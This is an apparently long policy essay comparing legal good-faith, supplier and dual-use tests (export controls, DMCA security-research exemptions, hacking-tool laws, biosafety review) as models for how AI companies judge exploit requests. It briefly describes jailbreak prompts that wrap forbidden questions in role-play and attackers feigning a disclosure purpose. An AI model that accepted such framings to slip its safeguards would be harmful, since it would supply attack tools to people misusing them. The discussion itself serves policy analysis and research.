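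BIS forecast only 170 additional licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. That estimate allows about half an hour for each form and leaves out legal advice, waiting time and the work of deciding that no application is necessary. That work may be considerable, since DLA Piper, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), calls ACE "highly fact-specific" and expects it to help with only a narrow subset of exports. BIS expected about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries to qualify and only 50 to need a licence, but even if it was right, the exporters of those 1,010 shipments would first have to establish that they qualified.

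The rules on intrusion software have changed little since. The eCFR text of ACE, current to August 2026, shows no amendment after May 2022. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) and *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) name changes concerning items such as lasers, spacecraft and metal powders. Further fixes would need Russia's consent, and SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, reports that Russian vetoes have already led other members to adopt some controls on their own. The EU revised its control list in September 2026, but The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes additions mainly for chipmaking, advanced computing and additive manufacturing.

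Recipient checks have become more demanding for computer chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect in November, requires exporters and overseas data centres to investigate who owns the customers that use advanced chips remotely. No equivalent rule covers penetration-testing software. A tester who runs it on an American server against a foreign client's network has not exported it, according to BIS, so the recipient conditions do not apply.

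### Judging the activity from a conversation

A person who wants help with vulnerability disclosure often gives an AI system evidence of it, such as a draft report or a log of the crash that revealed the flaw. But the Wassenaar definition also depends on where the information goes next, and the user may send the system's answer to the manufacturer, keep it or sell it.

The manufacturer could confirm that it had received a report, and a response team could confirm that it was handling an incident, but neither is likely to do so before the AI system has to answer. The Wassenaar text preserves governments' right to check afterwards whether an exchange qualified for the exemption. An AI provider could similarly review its own records, but these would rarely show what the user did outside the conversation.

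An attacker can easily pretend to be reporting a flaw to the manufacturer by asking for a proof of the flaw "to attach to the report". The system can make this lie less useful by fitting its answer to the stated task. A manufacturer needs to know where the flaw is and how to reproduce it, and an explanation of the cause usually helps. It has no apparent need for an exploit that hides from antivirus software or spreads to other machines, so a user who asks for those features gives the system a reason to doubt the stated purpose.

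Copying the Wassenaar exemption too closely would exclude much legitimate work. BIS says that routine sharing for general research doesn't count as disclosure if the recipient isn't responsible for a repair. Students, and engineers learning to recognize a class of flaws, would fail the same test. Export law permits most of their work for other reasons, such as the information being published or the country they live in. An AI company that copied only the exemption would need another rule to allow their requests.

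### Judging the recipient

An AI system usually has even less information about the recipient. A network address suggests a country, but a user can route the connection through another one, and an email address may suggest an employer. Neither would reveal that a government owns 25% of the user's company or that a consultant is working for an intelligence service.

Facts about a recipient, such as where they work, are easier to check than their purpose because they change slowly. A provider can confirm once that someone works for a hospital's security team and rely on this in later conversations. False documents and front companies can get past this check, and a real employee can misuse an account or pass on an answer. But it is still harder to obtain a convincing identity than to type a convincing explanation for a request.

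People without institutional backing are the most likely to lose out. Under ACE, the hospital engineer's employer is a favoured recipient anywhere outside the embargoed countries. A self-employed technician in China who repairs the same pump is not a favoured recipient, and would have to show that a particular export was for disclosure or incident response. A country rule in an AI system would likewise block many harmless users, and an attacker could avoid it by faking their location.

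"Reason to know" is easier to apply because it starts from what the sender has already learned. If a user asks for a way into a phone and mentions that it belongs to a former partner who must not find out, the system has reason to know that the access is unauthorized and can decline without verifying the user's identity. A user who asks an ordinary technical question without giving a reason would not have to prove a legitimate purpose first. The standard's weakness is that a careful attacker will leave out the incriminating detail.

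## Good faith as a test: the copyright exemptions for security research

Under American copyright law, the same act on the same device can be lawful or unlawful depending on why someone does it. A researcher who breaks the lock on a camera's firmware to look for security flaws may qualify for an exemption, while someone who breaks it only to see how the menus work may not. The general exemption for security researchers dates from 2015, so officials have had more than a decade to work out how to write good faith into a rule.

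### How a copyright rule reached security research

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumvention, with two limits that matter to researchers. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains the Register of Copyrights' advice on exemptions, bypassing a lock counts as circumvention only if it is done without the copyright owner's authority. The ban also applies only if access to the work normally requires something the owner has authorized, such as a password or a key.

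Permission must therefore come from the copyright owner. A hospital may own its pump, but the manufacturer usually owns the copyright in the firmware. An engineer who recovers the key and decrypts the firmware to look for flaws has bypassed an access control, even if the hospital asked for the work and nobody makes a pirate copy. American appeals courts disagree about whether the ban applies when the access has no connection to copyright infringement. One court required a connection in a 2004 case about garage door openers, and another rejected that requirement in a 2010 case about a program that played a video game automatically.

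Two early incidents convinced researchers that the risk was real. In 2001, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and several colleagues withdrew a conference paper on defeating music watermarks after a recording industry official warned that publishing it could expose them to action under the act. They published it later that year. In 2005, Alex Halderman, a Princeton graduate student, found security flaws in the copy protection software that some Sony BMG music CDs installed on customers' computers. He spent several weeks consulting lawyers before publishing, while customers' computers remained exposed. Neither researcher lost a case, but both incidents show that legal uncertainty could delay a warning.

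### The three permanent exemptions

Congress had foreseen part of the problem. The 1998 act contains permanent exemptions for three kinds of technical work.

The interoperability exemption lets a person who has lawfully obtained the right to use a program bypass a lock on part of it. The sole purpose must be to identify the elements that an independently created program needs to exchange information with it. Those elements must not already have been readily available to the person, and the analysis must not infringe copyright. An engineer could use this exemption to make a new monitor read data from the old pump, but not to look for flaws in the pump.

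The exemption for encryption research covers work on flaws in encryption that protects copyrighted works. The researcher must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully, must need to bypass the lock for the research, and must first have made a good-faith effort to get permission. The work must not infringe copyright or break other laws. A court then considers three further factors:

- whether the researcher spread the findings in a way that advances knowledge of encryption or in a way that helps people infringe copyright or breach security
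- whether the researcher is studying, working, or suitably trained or experienced in the field
- whether the researcher gave the copyright owner the findings, and when

The third permanent exemption, for security testing, covers access to a computer or network solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith, with the owner's or operator's authorization. The testing must not infringe copyright or break other laws. A court considers whether the tester used the results solely to improve the owner's or operator's security or shared them directly with the developer. It also considers whether the tester handled the results in a way that did not help others infringe copyright or break into systems.

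Researchers found these exemptions too narrow, partly because many flaws, such as a factory password in a camera, have nothing to do with encryption. The security testing exemption seems more relevant, but it was drafted for someone testing a client's system, and its factors don't suit research meant for the public. A researcher who buys a camera and publishes a flaw affecting every camera of that model is trying to protect strangers, but the first factor favours results used only for the owner or shared with the developer.

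The factors also leave researchers uncertain. A self-taught researcher can't know how heavily a judge will weigh their lack of formal training, or whether two weeks' notice to the manufacturer will be enough. A court that knows the facts can use these factors to judge fairly, but they are less help to a researcher who must decide beforehand whether to decrypt a file.

### The temporary exemption

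The exemptions that the Librarian grants every three years apply to the circumvention ban but not to the separate ban on supplying circumvention tools. Petitioners have to show that the circumvention ban will probably hinder lawful uses of a class of works during the next three years. The statute lets the Librarian exempt only a "class of works", but the Copyright Office has held since 2006 that it can narrow a class to particular uses or users. This is how a rule about copyrighted works came to contain a test of the researcher's conduct (Federal Register, 2024).

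The earliest exemptions for security work each dealt with one kind of product. In 2006, after the Sony BMG incident, the Librarian exempted research on music CDs whose copy protection created security flaws. A 2010 exemption covered video games on personal computers. The 2015 exemption was the first to cover security research on a wide range of devices, and the Librarian has since loosened it twice.

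| Condition | 2015 | 2018 | 2021, renewed unchanged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | Consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles, and implanted medical devices and their monitors if kept away from patients | Any device that runs a computer program | Any device that runs a computer program |
| Right to use the device | Lawfully acquired | Lawfully acquired, or tested with the owner's or operator's authorization | Same as 2018 |
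| Setting | A "controlled" environment designed to avoid harm | An environment designed to avoid harm | Same as 2018 |
| Other laws | The work must not break any | The work must not break any | Breaking another law does not cancel the exemption, but that law still applies |

The 2015 device list was a compromise between researchers, who wanted to examine all kinds of software, and manufacturers and regulators, who worried about cars and medical equipment. The Librarian delayed most of the exemption for a year to give other agencies time to respond, but let research on voting machines begin immediately. Oddly, the list covered pacemakers that no patient would use but not hospital bedside pumps, which were neither implants nor consumer products, so research on the pumps had to wait until 2018.

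In 2018, the Librarian removed the list of eligible devices after researchers objected that it excluded important systems, such as building controls and industrial equipment. Some of these systems are too large or expensive to buy, so the requirement of a lawfully acquired device would still have blocked the work. The Librarian therefore also allowed testing with the owner's or operator's authorization. Researchers also feared that the word "controlled" confined them to laboratories, although some flaws appear only when a system is running in its normal setting. The Librarian removed the word for this reason but kept the requirement to avoid harm.

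Before the 2021 change, a researcher who broke any other law while testing also lost the copyright exemption, even if that law had nothing to do with copyright. Whether someone had violated section 1201 could therefore depend on unsettled questions in computer-access law. Under the new wording, a researcher who breaks another law can still be liable under that law but keeps the exemption.

Further changes to the wording are harder to obtain than renewal. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2018) introduced a quicker procedure for renewing exemptions that nobody seriously opposes, but only with their existing wording. Anyone who wants to change the wording has to file a new petition with supporting evidence.

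### What good faith requires

The regulation defines good-faith security research by its purpose, its setting and the use of its results. The researcher must access the program "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw, in a setting designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must use the results "primarily" to promote the security or safety of the class of devices that run the program, or of their users, and must not use or keep the results in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

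The purpose requirement concerns a person's state of mind, and it is partly circular because the definition of good-faith research includes the words "good-faith testing". Researchers asked the Office to delete "solely", since a person may examine a camera to protect its owners and also to finish a doctorate or earn a fee. The Office kept the word. A sensible reading is that "solely" limits what the person wants from the software, not their reasons for doing security work. On that reading, a paid tester still qualifies, but someone who copies the manufacturer's product designs while looking for flaws does not.

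The condition on how the research is done mostly concerns conduct. An investigator can see whether the engineer tested the pump on a bench or while it was delivering medicine to a patient. "Designed to avoid harm" does refer to planning, but careful planning leaves evidence, such as a spare device, an isolated network or a backup. The condition concerns safety rather than motive, so a careless researcher with good intentions can fail it.

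The test of how results are used depends on both conduct and purpose. Reporting a flaw to the manufacturer, publishing it, selling it to a criminal and leaving stolen files on an open server are all observable acts. But the word "primarily" requires a judgment about purpose when one act serves several ends. For example, publication may warn owners, embarrass the manufacturer and instruct attackers. Most evidence of how results are used appears only after the research is finished.

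An honest researcher and a thief can both buy the camera, decrypt its firmware on a bench and find the factory password. Up to that point, the thief may have met every condition an observer could check. The definition distinguishes them by their intent and what they do next.

### The AI exemption that the Librarian refused

In the 2024 proceeding, supporters of AI research asked for an exemption modelled on the one for security research. The original petitioner, Weiss, wanted to study bias in generative AI models. The Hacking Policy Council, a group that advocates legal protection for security research, proposed covering "trustworthiness" more generally. It worried that getting a model to discriminate by race, for example, might not count as finding a security flaw, so in *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) it asked for protection "not limited to security or safety".

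Two opponents, organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, complained that the wording of the purpose was "effectively without any limit at all". The Register still accepted trustworthiness research as a coherent category, because researchers worked in much the same way whatever harmful output they were looking for. One study in the record had tried the same kinds of prompts on 13 forbidden subjects, including malware, hate speech and legal advice. That similarity helped the petitioners define their category, but it also means that an observer who saw only the technique could learn little about the aim behind it.

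The Register then narrowed the proposal to generative AI systems that a provider runs on its own servers, since the evidence concerned services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. The research was probably lawful under copyright law in other respects. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Register still recommended against the exemption because the circumvention ban was not what was preventing the research.

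The petitioners had described three obstacles. The first was that researchers needed an account, which a provider could suspend. A login system is a standard example of an access control, but the researchers proposed to open new accounts or borrow a colleague's. Most federal trial courts have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even without permission. The second was limits on how many requests a user can send in a given time. The Register found that these limits do not control access in the statutory sense, and that slowing down to stay within them is closer to compliance than to evasion.

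The third was the safeguards that stop a model from producing harmful answers. Researchers get round them with "jailbreak" prompts, such as a forbidden question placed inside a role-play. The Register reasoned that a system processes these prompts like any others, and that an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts also gets through the filters. On that reasoning, the safeguards don't control access to a copyrighted work, and jailbreaking probably doesn't count as circumvention. The record on these points was thin, and the Register's reasoning doesn't bind a court. Someone who broke into the login system could still violate the ban.

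The real obstacle was the provider's control of the service. In one study, Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts to jailbreak its chatbot Ernie, so the researchers could not test it fully. Midjourney twice banned a researcher who had reported that it could reproduce copyrighted images. The researcher opened two more accounts and finished the project. A copyright exemption would not have stopped either company from closing an account. An exemption that required the provider's authorization would also have been useless, because the petitioners' complaint was that providers withheld authorization.

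The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's post *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* presents the refusal as good news because the Office had said that common techniques for testing AI do not by themselves violate section 1201. This helps researchers who feared a lawsuit, but not those who fear losing an account, since their access still depends on how the company interprets its own terms.

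### The exemptions for 2027 to 2030

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Blaze and Bellovin were among those who asked for the security research exemption to continue unchanged (*Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*). On 28 October 2026, the Copyright Office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption but one (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The security research exemption is among those due for renewal (Gayed, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, 2026).

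The Office also grouped the more contested requests into ten classes for public comment. The classes Gayed names concern captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, and none of these is about security or AI research. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026 and the last in March 2027.

The exemption for repairing medical devices is the one that lost its quick renewal. The manufacturer Philips, the trade association AdvaMed and a group of entertainment associations opposed renewing it, and the Office decided that their new evidence called for a full review. The exemption remains in force until October 2027. If the Librarian then let it lapse, the hospital engineer could still decrypt the pump's firmware to investigate a security flaw, but might have no exemption to do so to replace a worn part. Engineers would have a reason to describe repairs as security research,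 and a manufacturer would find it hard to prove otherwise from the decryption alone.

### The Justice Department's version

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes unauthorized access to computers. In May 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors to decline a case under that act if the available evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The department adapted its definition of such research from the copyright exemption.

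It kept the same structure of purpose, manner and use of results. It changed "accessing a computer program" to accessing a computer, and the results could now be used to protect online services as well as devices. The department required researchers to work in a manner designed to avoid harm, rather than in a harmless environment, which makes more sense for a website that the researcher can't move to a laboratory. It also dropped the clause about copyright infringement.

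The department's charging policy omits the copyright exemption's requirement that the researcher own the device or have its owner's authorization. Including it would have defeated the purpose, because people with authorization have little need for protection from a charge of unauthorized access. Without that requirement, which a receipt or a letter can show was met, the policy relies more on good faith. Good faith may be the only thing that distinguishes a researcher who tests a stranger's server from a criminal intruder.

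Prosecutors can handle that burden better than most because they act after the event and can obtain messages, payment records and the files that the person took. The policy gives the example of someone who finds flaws in a system in order to extort money from its owner, which is not good faith even if the person calls it research. A ransom demand is enough to prove that purpose, whatever the person claimed beforehand.

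The policy gives researchers only limited protection. It guides federal prosecutors but creates no rights that a defendant can enforce in court, and the department can change it. State prosecutors can still bring charges under state law, and companies can still sue.

### How little a stated purpose shifts the odds

An AI system that receives a request for an exploit usually has only the user's word about the purpose. The user's claim is stronger evidence of honesty when honest users make it much more often than dishonest users do. The odds that the user is honest, given the claim, equal the odds before the claim multiplied by the share of honest users who make it divided by the share of dishonest users who make it.

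Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people ask for a working exploit for the same camera, and 900 of them are honest.

| What the user offers | Honest users who offer it | Dishonest users who offer it | Odds that such a user is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 |
| A stated research purpose | 720 | 60 | 12 to 1 |
| The same, once everyone knows that it helps | 810 | 95 | 8.5 to 1 |
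| The same, if liars expect punishment | 720 | 10 | 72 to 1 |
| Proof of a job in security | 450 | 2 | 225 to 1 |

At first, the statement slightly reduces the dishonest share, from 10% to about 8%, because some attackers don't bother to give a reason. But if the system starts to answer everyone who mentions research, attackers have more to gain from the statement than honest users do, and nearly all attackers will include it. The dishonest share among those who make the statement then rises to slightly over 10%. Proof of employment is much stronger evidence because few attackers can produce it, but half of the honest users in this example can't either.

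The figures are invented, and the real proportions are unknown and will vary by request. Whatever the proportions, a claim does not help distinguish honest users from dishonest ones when both are equally likely to make it.

### Punishing false claims afterwards

A defender of the good-faith test can reply that copyright law leaves disputes to the courts afterwards, so it has never depended on believing people in advance. The fear of a lawsuit or criminal charges discourages people from abusing the exemption. In the table, the expectation of punishment reduces false claims from 60 to 10, which raises the odds that a claim is true from 12:1 to 72:1 without any check at the time of the request.

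A good-faith test makes sense in copyright law because decrypting a camera's firmware at home usually does limited damage by itself, so a court can wait to see what happens to the results. The test also means that thousands of honest researchers don't have to apply for permission.

The argument is weaker for an AI company. Punishment requires someone to discover the misuse, connect it to a conversation and identify the user, who may have registered from a country that won't cooperate, using a disposable email address. Punishment may also come too late, because no one can withdraw an exploit that has taken over thousands of cameras.

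Companies can bring their situation somewhat closer to the law's. If they keep records of conversations, a user's false statement could help a prosecutor show that the user planned to deceive. A user whose identity the company has verified also has more to lose from lying. Both measures give the company a reason beyond the claim itself to believe it, and they help most with requests where the possible harm is small enough to put right later.

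### Purpose and conduct in a conversation

When a user states a purpose, an AI system sees only the statement, which it can rarely check and a liar can write in seconds. Asking for a reason puts little direct burden on legitimate users. Refusing those who give a poor reason burdens them more, since beginners and people writing in a second language may explain an honest project badly. An experienced attacker is likely to know which phrases sound professional.

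A stated purpose still helps the system fit its answer to the task, as with a user who claims to be reporting a flaw. Someone who wants to fix a flaw in the pump needs an explanation of the cause and help with the repair, and the system can give both without deciding whether the stated purpose is true.

The system has more evidence about conduct. A request may show whether the target is a device on the user's bench or a public address, and whether the user wants a harmless demonstration or a program that steals data. When the system runs the commands, it can also monitor their effects and stop if a supposed test device turns out to contain patients' records. The system largely cannot check the part of the copyright definition that deals with results, because the user acts on them after the conversation.

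The system can check some of this conduct, particularly when the user uploads the firmware or lets the system operate the test equipment. A user can still describe a live camera as a spare one, or move a finished exploit from the bench to a stranger's network. But faking safe work is harder for an attacker than faking a good motive, because the system can build the safe conditions into its help. For example, it might write a demonstration that works only on the connected device and changes nothing on it, which the attacker would have to rewrite.

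The more rigidly a company defines safe conduct, the more legitimate users its system will refuse. A rule that allowed help only with isolated laboratory devices would repeat the mistake that the Librarian corrected in 2018, because some flaws appear only in working buildings and networks. For live tests, the system could check for suitable precautions, such as a maintenance window, a backup and a way to stop. It would also have to consider whether the owner had agreed, since a researcher can be careful and well-meaning without having permission.

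## Carrying out an act and supplying the means

The copyright exemption for security research lets the hospital engineer decrypt the old pump's firmware to look for flaws. It doesn't protect a specialist who writes a decryption program and sells it to the engineer. A separate part of the 1998 act bans trafficking in circumvention tools, and the U.S. Copyright Office noted in its 2024 advice that the Librarian has no authority to grant exemptions from that ban. An engineer who can't write the program may therefore be free to do the research but have no lawful way to buy the program needed for it.

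An AI system that writes the program for the engineer does the specialist's job. Rules written for suppliers may therefore suit it better than those written for researchers.

### The American ban on trafficking

Under the statute, as the U.S. Copyright Office publishes it, nobody may make, import, offer or provide a product, service or component that meets any one of three conditions:

- someone designed or produced it primarily to circumvent an access control
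- it has only a limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention
- the supplier markets it for circumvention, or knows that a partner is doing so

Because meeting one condition is enough to break the law, a company that sells an ordinary debugger could do so by advertising it as a way to unlock films. A program that only breaks digital locks is illegal however carefully it is advertised.

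The best-known case on this test concerned DeCSS, a small program that removed the encryption from DVDs. Eric Corley posted it on the website of the hacker magazine *2600* in 1999, and eight film studios sued. The defence argued that programmers had written DeCSS so that people could play their own discs on computers running Linux. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal trial court held that the program's primary purpose was obvious because all it did was decrypt DVDs. It made no difference what the programmers hoped to do with the decrypted films. Corley couldn't use the exemptions for reverse engineering and encryption research because he had done neither. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2001.

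Corley had also linked to other sites that offered DeCSS. The trial court set a stricter standard for links, requiring proof that the person linking knew the program was on the other site, knew it was illegal to offer it, and kept the link in order to spread it.

The permanent exemptions let people supply tools in limited circumstances. An encryption researcher may give a tool to a collaborator or to someone checking the results. A person who has worked out how to make two programs exchange information may share the means, but only for that purpose. The provision on security testing lets people distribute tools for authorized tests, but only if the tool does not "otherwise violate" the trafficking ban, a condition that cancels much of the permission.

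For locks that prevent copying rather than access, Congress banned the tools for breaking them but not the act itself. A person who has lawfully bought a disc may break its copy lock without violating the circumvention rules, but nobody may sell that person a program to break it. The legal commentary *§ 3.02 Digital Millennium Copyright Act* explains that Congress left the act legal to preserve the buyer's right to make fair use of the work. Treating suppliers more strictly makes some sense because one program can equip thousands of people, but it means that only buyers with the skill to break the lock themselves can exercise that right.

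### Criminal law on hacking tools

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, also requires member states to criminalize making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" to commit offences such as illegal access. The rule responds to a worry, described in the Council of Europe's explanatory report, that demand for hacking tools would create a black market.

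Article 6 covers devices designed primarily for crime, a compromise the drafters expected to exclude most dual-use tools. Limiting the rule to devices designed exclusively for crime would have made it almost impossible to enforce, because prosecutors could rarely have proved that a device had no other purpose. If the rule had covered every device, guilt would have depended on intent alone. Article 6 also requires direct intent that someone use the device for an offence, and it excludes tools made for authorized testing.

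The British offence depends less on what the tool was designed to do. Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to supply an "article" intending that someone use it for a computer crime, or believing that such use is likely. The article can be any program or electronic data, and it need not be designed primarily for crime.

"Likely" is hard to interpret when a tool has many users. Suppose 10,000 people download a network scanner and each, independently, has a one in 1,000 chance of using it for a crime. About ten will do so, and the chance that at least one will is above 99.99%. If one criminal user were enough to make criminal use "likely", supplying any popular scanner would be an offence.

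The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes in England and Wales, tells prosecutors in its guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, to consider whether the developer made the tool solely for crime, whether legitimate channels sell it widely, and whether it has many installations and widespread legitimate uses. Prosecutors should also compare how the offender used the tool with its original purpose. They should consider what the supplier thought about the recipients, since sending a tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals is different from posting it openly. Suspecting that someone will misuse the tool is not enough for a conviction.

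These factors favour established products, because a researcher's new tool has no installed base, however useful it may be. The CyberUp Campaign, which wants the act reformed, complained in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) that the guidance left security professionals unsure of their legal position.

Germany added section 202c to its criminal code in 2007. It punishes people who prepare a computer crime by making or supplying passwords, or programs whose purpose is to commit such a crime. The government's explanation of the bill alarmed security professionals because it suggested that the section could cover a program even if crime was only one of its purposes. The head of a penetration-testing company, a computer science professor and a Linux user challenged the section before the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG).

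The court rejected all three complaints in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), but its reasoning largely reassured the complainants. It held that a program's purpose is different from its suitability, so even a program especially suitable for crime falls outside the offence unless its developer intended a criminal use. That intention must also be visible in the program's construction or in advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Nmap, the common network scanner that the professor taught students to use, therefore fell outside the offence.

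The testing company also collected genuine malware from dubious internet forums. The BVerfG accepted that the offence could cover this software, but the company was not preparing a crime because it used the software with its clients' consent. Passing malware to people the company could not assume were trustworthy would be riskier. A supplier who expects some recipients to misuse it, and accepts this, can be guilty even if the supplier's own purpose is legitimate. Posting malware freely on the internet would suggest that the supplier accepts misuse.

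### Reforms since 2024

Recent reform efforts in both countries have focused on researchers who access systems. The German justice ministry's draft, BMJ (2024), aimed to separate acceptable security research from criminal conduct. Kipker points out in *The new cybercriminal law* that the draft would have amended the offences of spying on, intercepting and altering data but left section 202c unchanged. Germany's computing society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), was still criticizing that section in August 2026, although the governing parties have promised researchers legal certainty.

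Britain's security minister said in December 2025 that the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. An opposition proposal in February 2026 would have required a review of such a defence to the unauthorized access offence (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The King's Speech in May promised to update the act. *Cyber law update in King's Speech 2026* (Rowe, 2026) reports that the plans include a legal way for professionals to secure computer systems. A defence to unauthorized access would not by itself protect someone who supplies a tool.

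### Why an AI system resembles a supplier

When an AI system writes an exploit for the camera with the factory password, the user decides whether to run it and on whose camera. A person who sells or publishes an exploit also leaves those decisions to whoever obtains it.

A second premise is that a supplier, like an AI system, has to decide before the recipient has done anything. The third is that suppliers and AI companies both make decisions that apply to many people at once. A company that trains its system to answer a certain kind of request has decided to answer everyone who sends it, much as a shop that stocks a product has decided to sell it to its customers in general.

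If these premises are right, a company should judge its system's answers by what a supplier can know: what it made, how it promoted the product, and what it had learned about the recipient. It shouldn't rely on the user's promise to behave well. The comparison is about which tests suit an AI company, and doesn't establish that these statutes apply to one.

The argument does not settle whether the thing supplied is the model or the individual answer. A general-purpose model would almost always pass a test of primary purpose, because most people use it for harmless work, so applying the test to the model would permit nearly every answer. The test is useful in a refusal policy only if it applies to the particular program or explanation that the user requests.

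### Where the comparison weakens

An AI system writes something new for one person, so it is more like a locksmith who cuts a key to a customer's drawing than a shop that sells finished products. Primary purpose still works as a criterion, and may even be easier to judge. The German court had to infer a developer's intention from a finished program, but a user who commissions code has to describe what it should do. The supplier's knowledge also remains relevant, because the supplier is dealing with one known request instead of thousands of anonymous downloads. Marketing is mostly irrelevant, since a company's advertisements for a programming assistant are not evidence about a particular exploit.

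An AI system can also ask a question before it answers, which a download page usually can't. But a general duty to ask would mostly delay honest people, because a dishonest user can prepare a reassuring reply. Under a modest version of the British standard of belief, the system should act on whatever the conversation reveals, and ask when the reply would change what it supplies. If a user wants help with "the camera", asking for the model number and whether the camera is in use may lead to a safer answer, whatever the user's motives.

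Teaching is a harder case. The German professor had heard reports of students misusing the tools, believed that a small proportion did, and told students to stop. The BVerfG did not decide whether he accepted the misuse by continuing to teach, because the law didn't cover the tools. An AI company is in a similar position on a much larger scale, since it can be sure that somebody will misuse its system's explanations. If that general knowledge were enough to require a refusal, the system couldn't teach security at all.

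Primary purpose helps little in judging teaching, because an explanation of why factory passwords are dangerous is equally useful to a manufacturer and a burglar. Section 202c covers programs and passwords, so it excludes most explanations. The British definition of an article could plausibly include written instructions in a computer file, but the supplier would still have to intend or expect them to be used in a crime. The best standard for explanations is therefore what the teacher knows about the particular learner, though primary purpose remains useful for judging finished code.

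The last objection is that AI systems increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks themselves. An agent that logs in to a stranger's camera has accessed it, so a standard written for suppliers is inadequate. The access should be judged by whether the camera's owner agreed to it. American copyright law can treat the same party as both actor and supplier, because its ban on trafficking in circumvention covers services. A firm that unlocks devices for customers performs the circumvention and also sells it.

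In a British case, two police officers asked a computer operator to look up information in a police database for private reasons that the operator didn't know about. A court held that the officers had not committed the unauthorized access offence. The CPS guidance quotes the House of Lords' later view that the operator had also stayed within their authority, by answering a request made in proper form. An AI agent that follows plausible instructions could likewise obtain access for a dishonest user without knowing the user's purpose. The operator at least had authority to use the database, but an agent sent to scan a stranger's network may have none, which is another reason that running a scan raises different questions from explaining one.

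### Applying primary purpose, marketing and knowledge

| | Primary purpose of the answer | Marketing | Knowledge of likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the system see it? | Often for complete programs, rarely for fragments or explanations | Not in the request, but the company knows its own advertising | Only if the user reveals something |
| Can anyone check it? | Yes, by reading or running the code | Yes, if the advertising is public | Seldom during the conversation |
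| How easily can someone fake it? | By asking for the parts separately | By using coded language or private sales | By leaving out the incriminating detail |
| What does it cost legitimate users? | Little, except for testers who need realistic attack tools | Almost nothing | Little if the system needs real evidence, much if suspicion is enough |

Marketing is more useful for judging businesses than individual users. Many companies build products on another company's model, and the model's provider can read their advertising. If a business promises secret access to a partner's phone, that is evidence of its customers' likely purposes, even if each request for code looks ordinary.

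A rule for individual requests has to set how strong the evidence of likely misuse must be before the system refuses. If the system refuses whenever it suspects misuse, it will turn away the engineer who asks awkwardly about getting past the pump's password. The British rule would require something closer to a belief that the person asking will probably commit an offence. An AI company could reasonably refuse on weaker evidence when an exploit could cause severe damage, because a refusal is less serious than a criminal conviction and the user can often find help elsewhere.

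A primary-purpose test can also be too strict on its own. A penetration tester may need a program designed only for attack, and German law allows the tester to obtain it for work the client has approved. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) advised testers to document their procedures and the client's consent. An AI company would need comparable evidence to make the same allowance, and it could collect that evidence more reliably through verified access than by relying on what a user claims in the request.

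## Listing dangerous research and weighing its benefits

American officials who regulate biological research mostly assume that scientists mean well. Few applicants for federal grants intend to build a weapon, so a test of good faith would screen out almost nobody. Officials have instead classified projects by what they study and what could go wrong. They worry that someone else will misuse the results and that an accident will release a dangerous organism from a laboratory.

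### From seven kinds of experiment to a list of agents

In 2004, the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, trace the later policies back to this report, which recommended a review of "experiments of concern". It named seven classes of experiment, those that would:

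- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The classes name no organisms, so a reviewer had to consider any project that might have one of these effects.

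The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which defined "dual-use research of concern" in 2007. The term covers research that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The word "directly" is important because nearly any discovery about infection might eventually help a weapon maker. The board wanted to review only discoveries that would help without much further work, though someone still had to decide which projects met that test.

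A federal policy of March 2012, issued during the dispute over publishing the H5N1 bird flu studies, made the first step more mechanical. Reviewers had to consider a project only if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could be expected to have one of seven listed effects. They then decided whether it met a definition much like the board's. The list of effects largely followed the 2004 classes, but it dropped the separate class for weapons and added making a host population more susceptible to disease and recreating an extinct agent. A companion policy in 2014 required universities and other institutions to identify such projects themselves.

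The grid below shows what happens to 1,000 pathogen projects under a rule of this kind. The numbers are invented.

| | Listed effect expected | No listed effect expected |
|---|---|---|
| Listed agent | 6 projects, reviewed | 54 projects, not reviewed |
| Unlisted agent | 44 projects, not reviewed | 896 projects, not reviewed |

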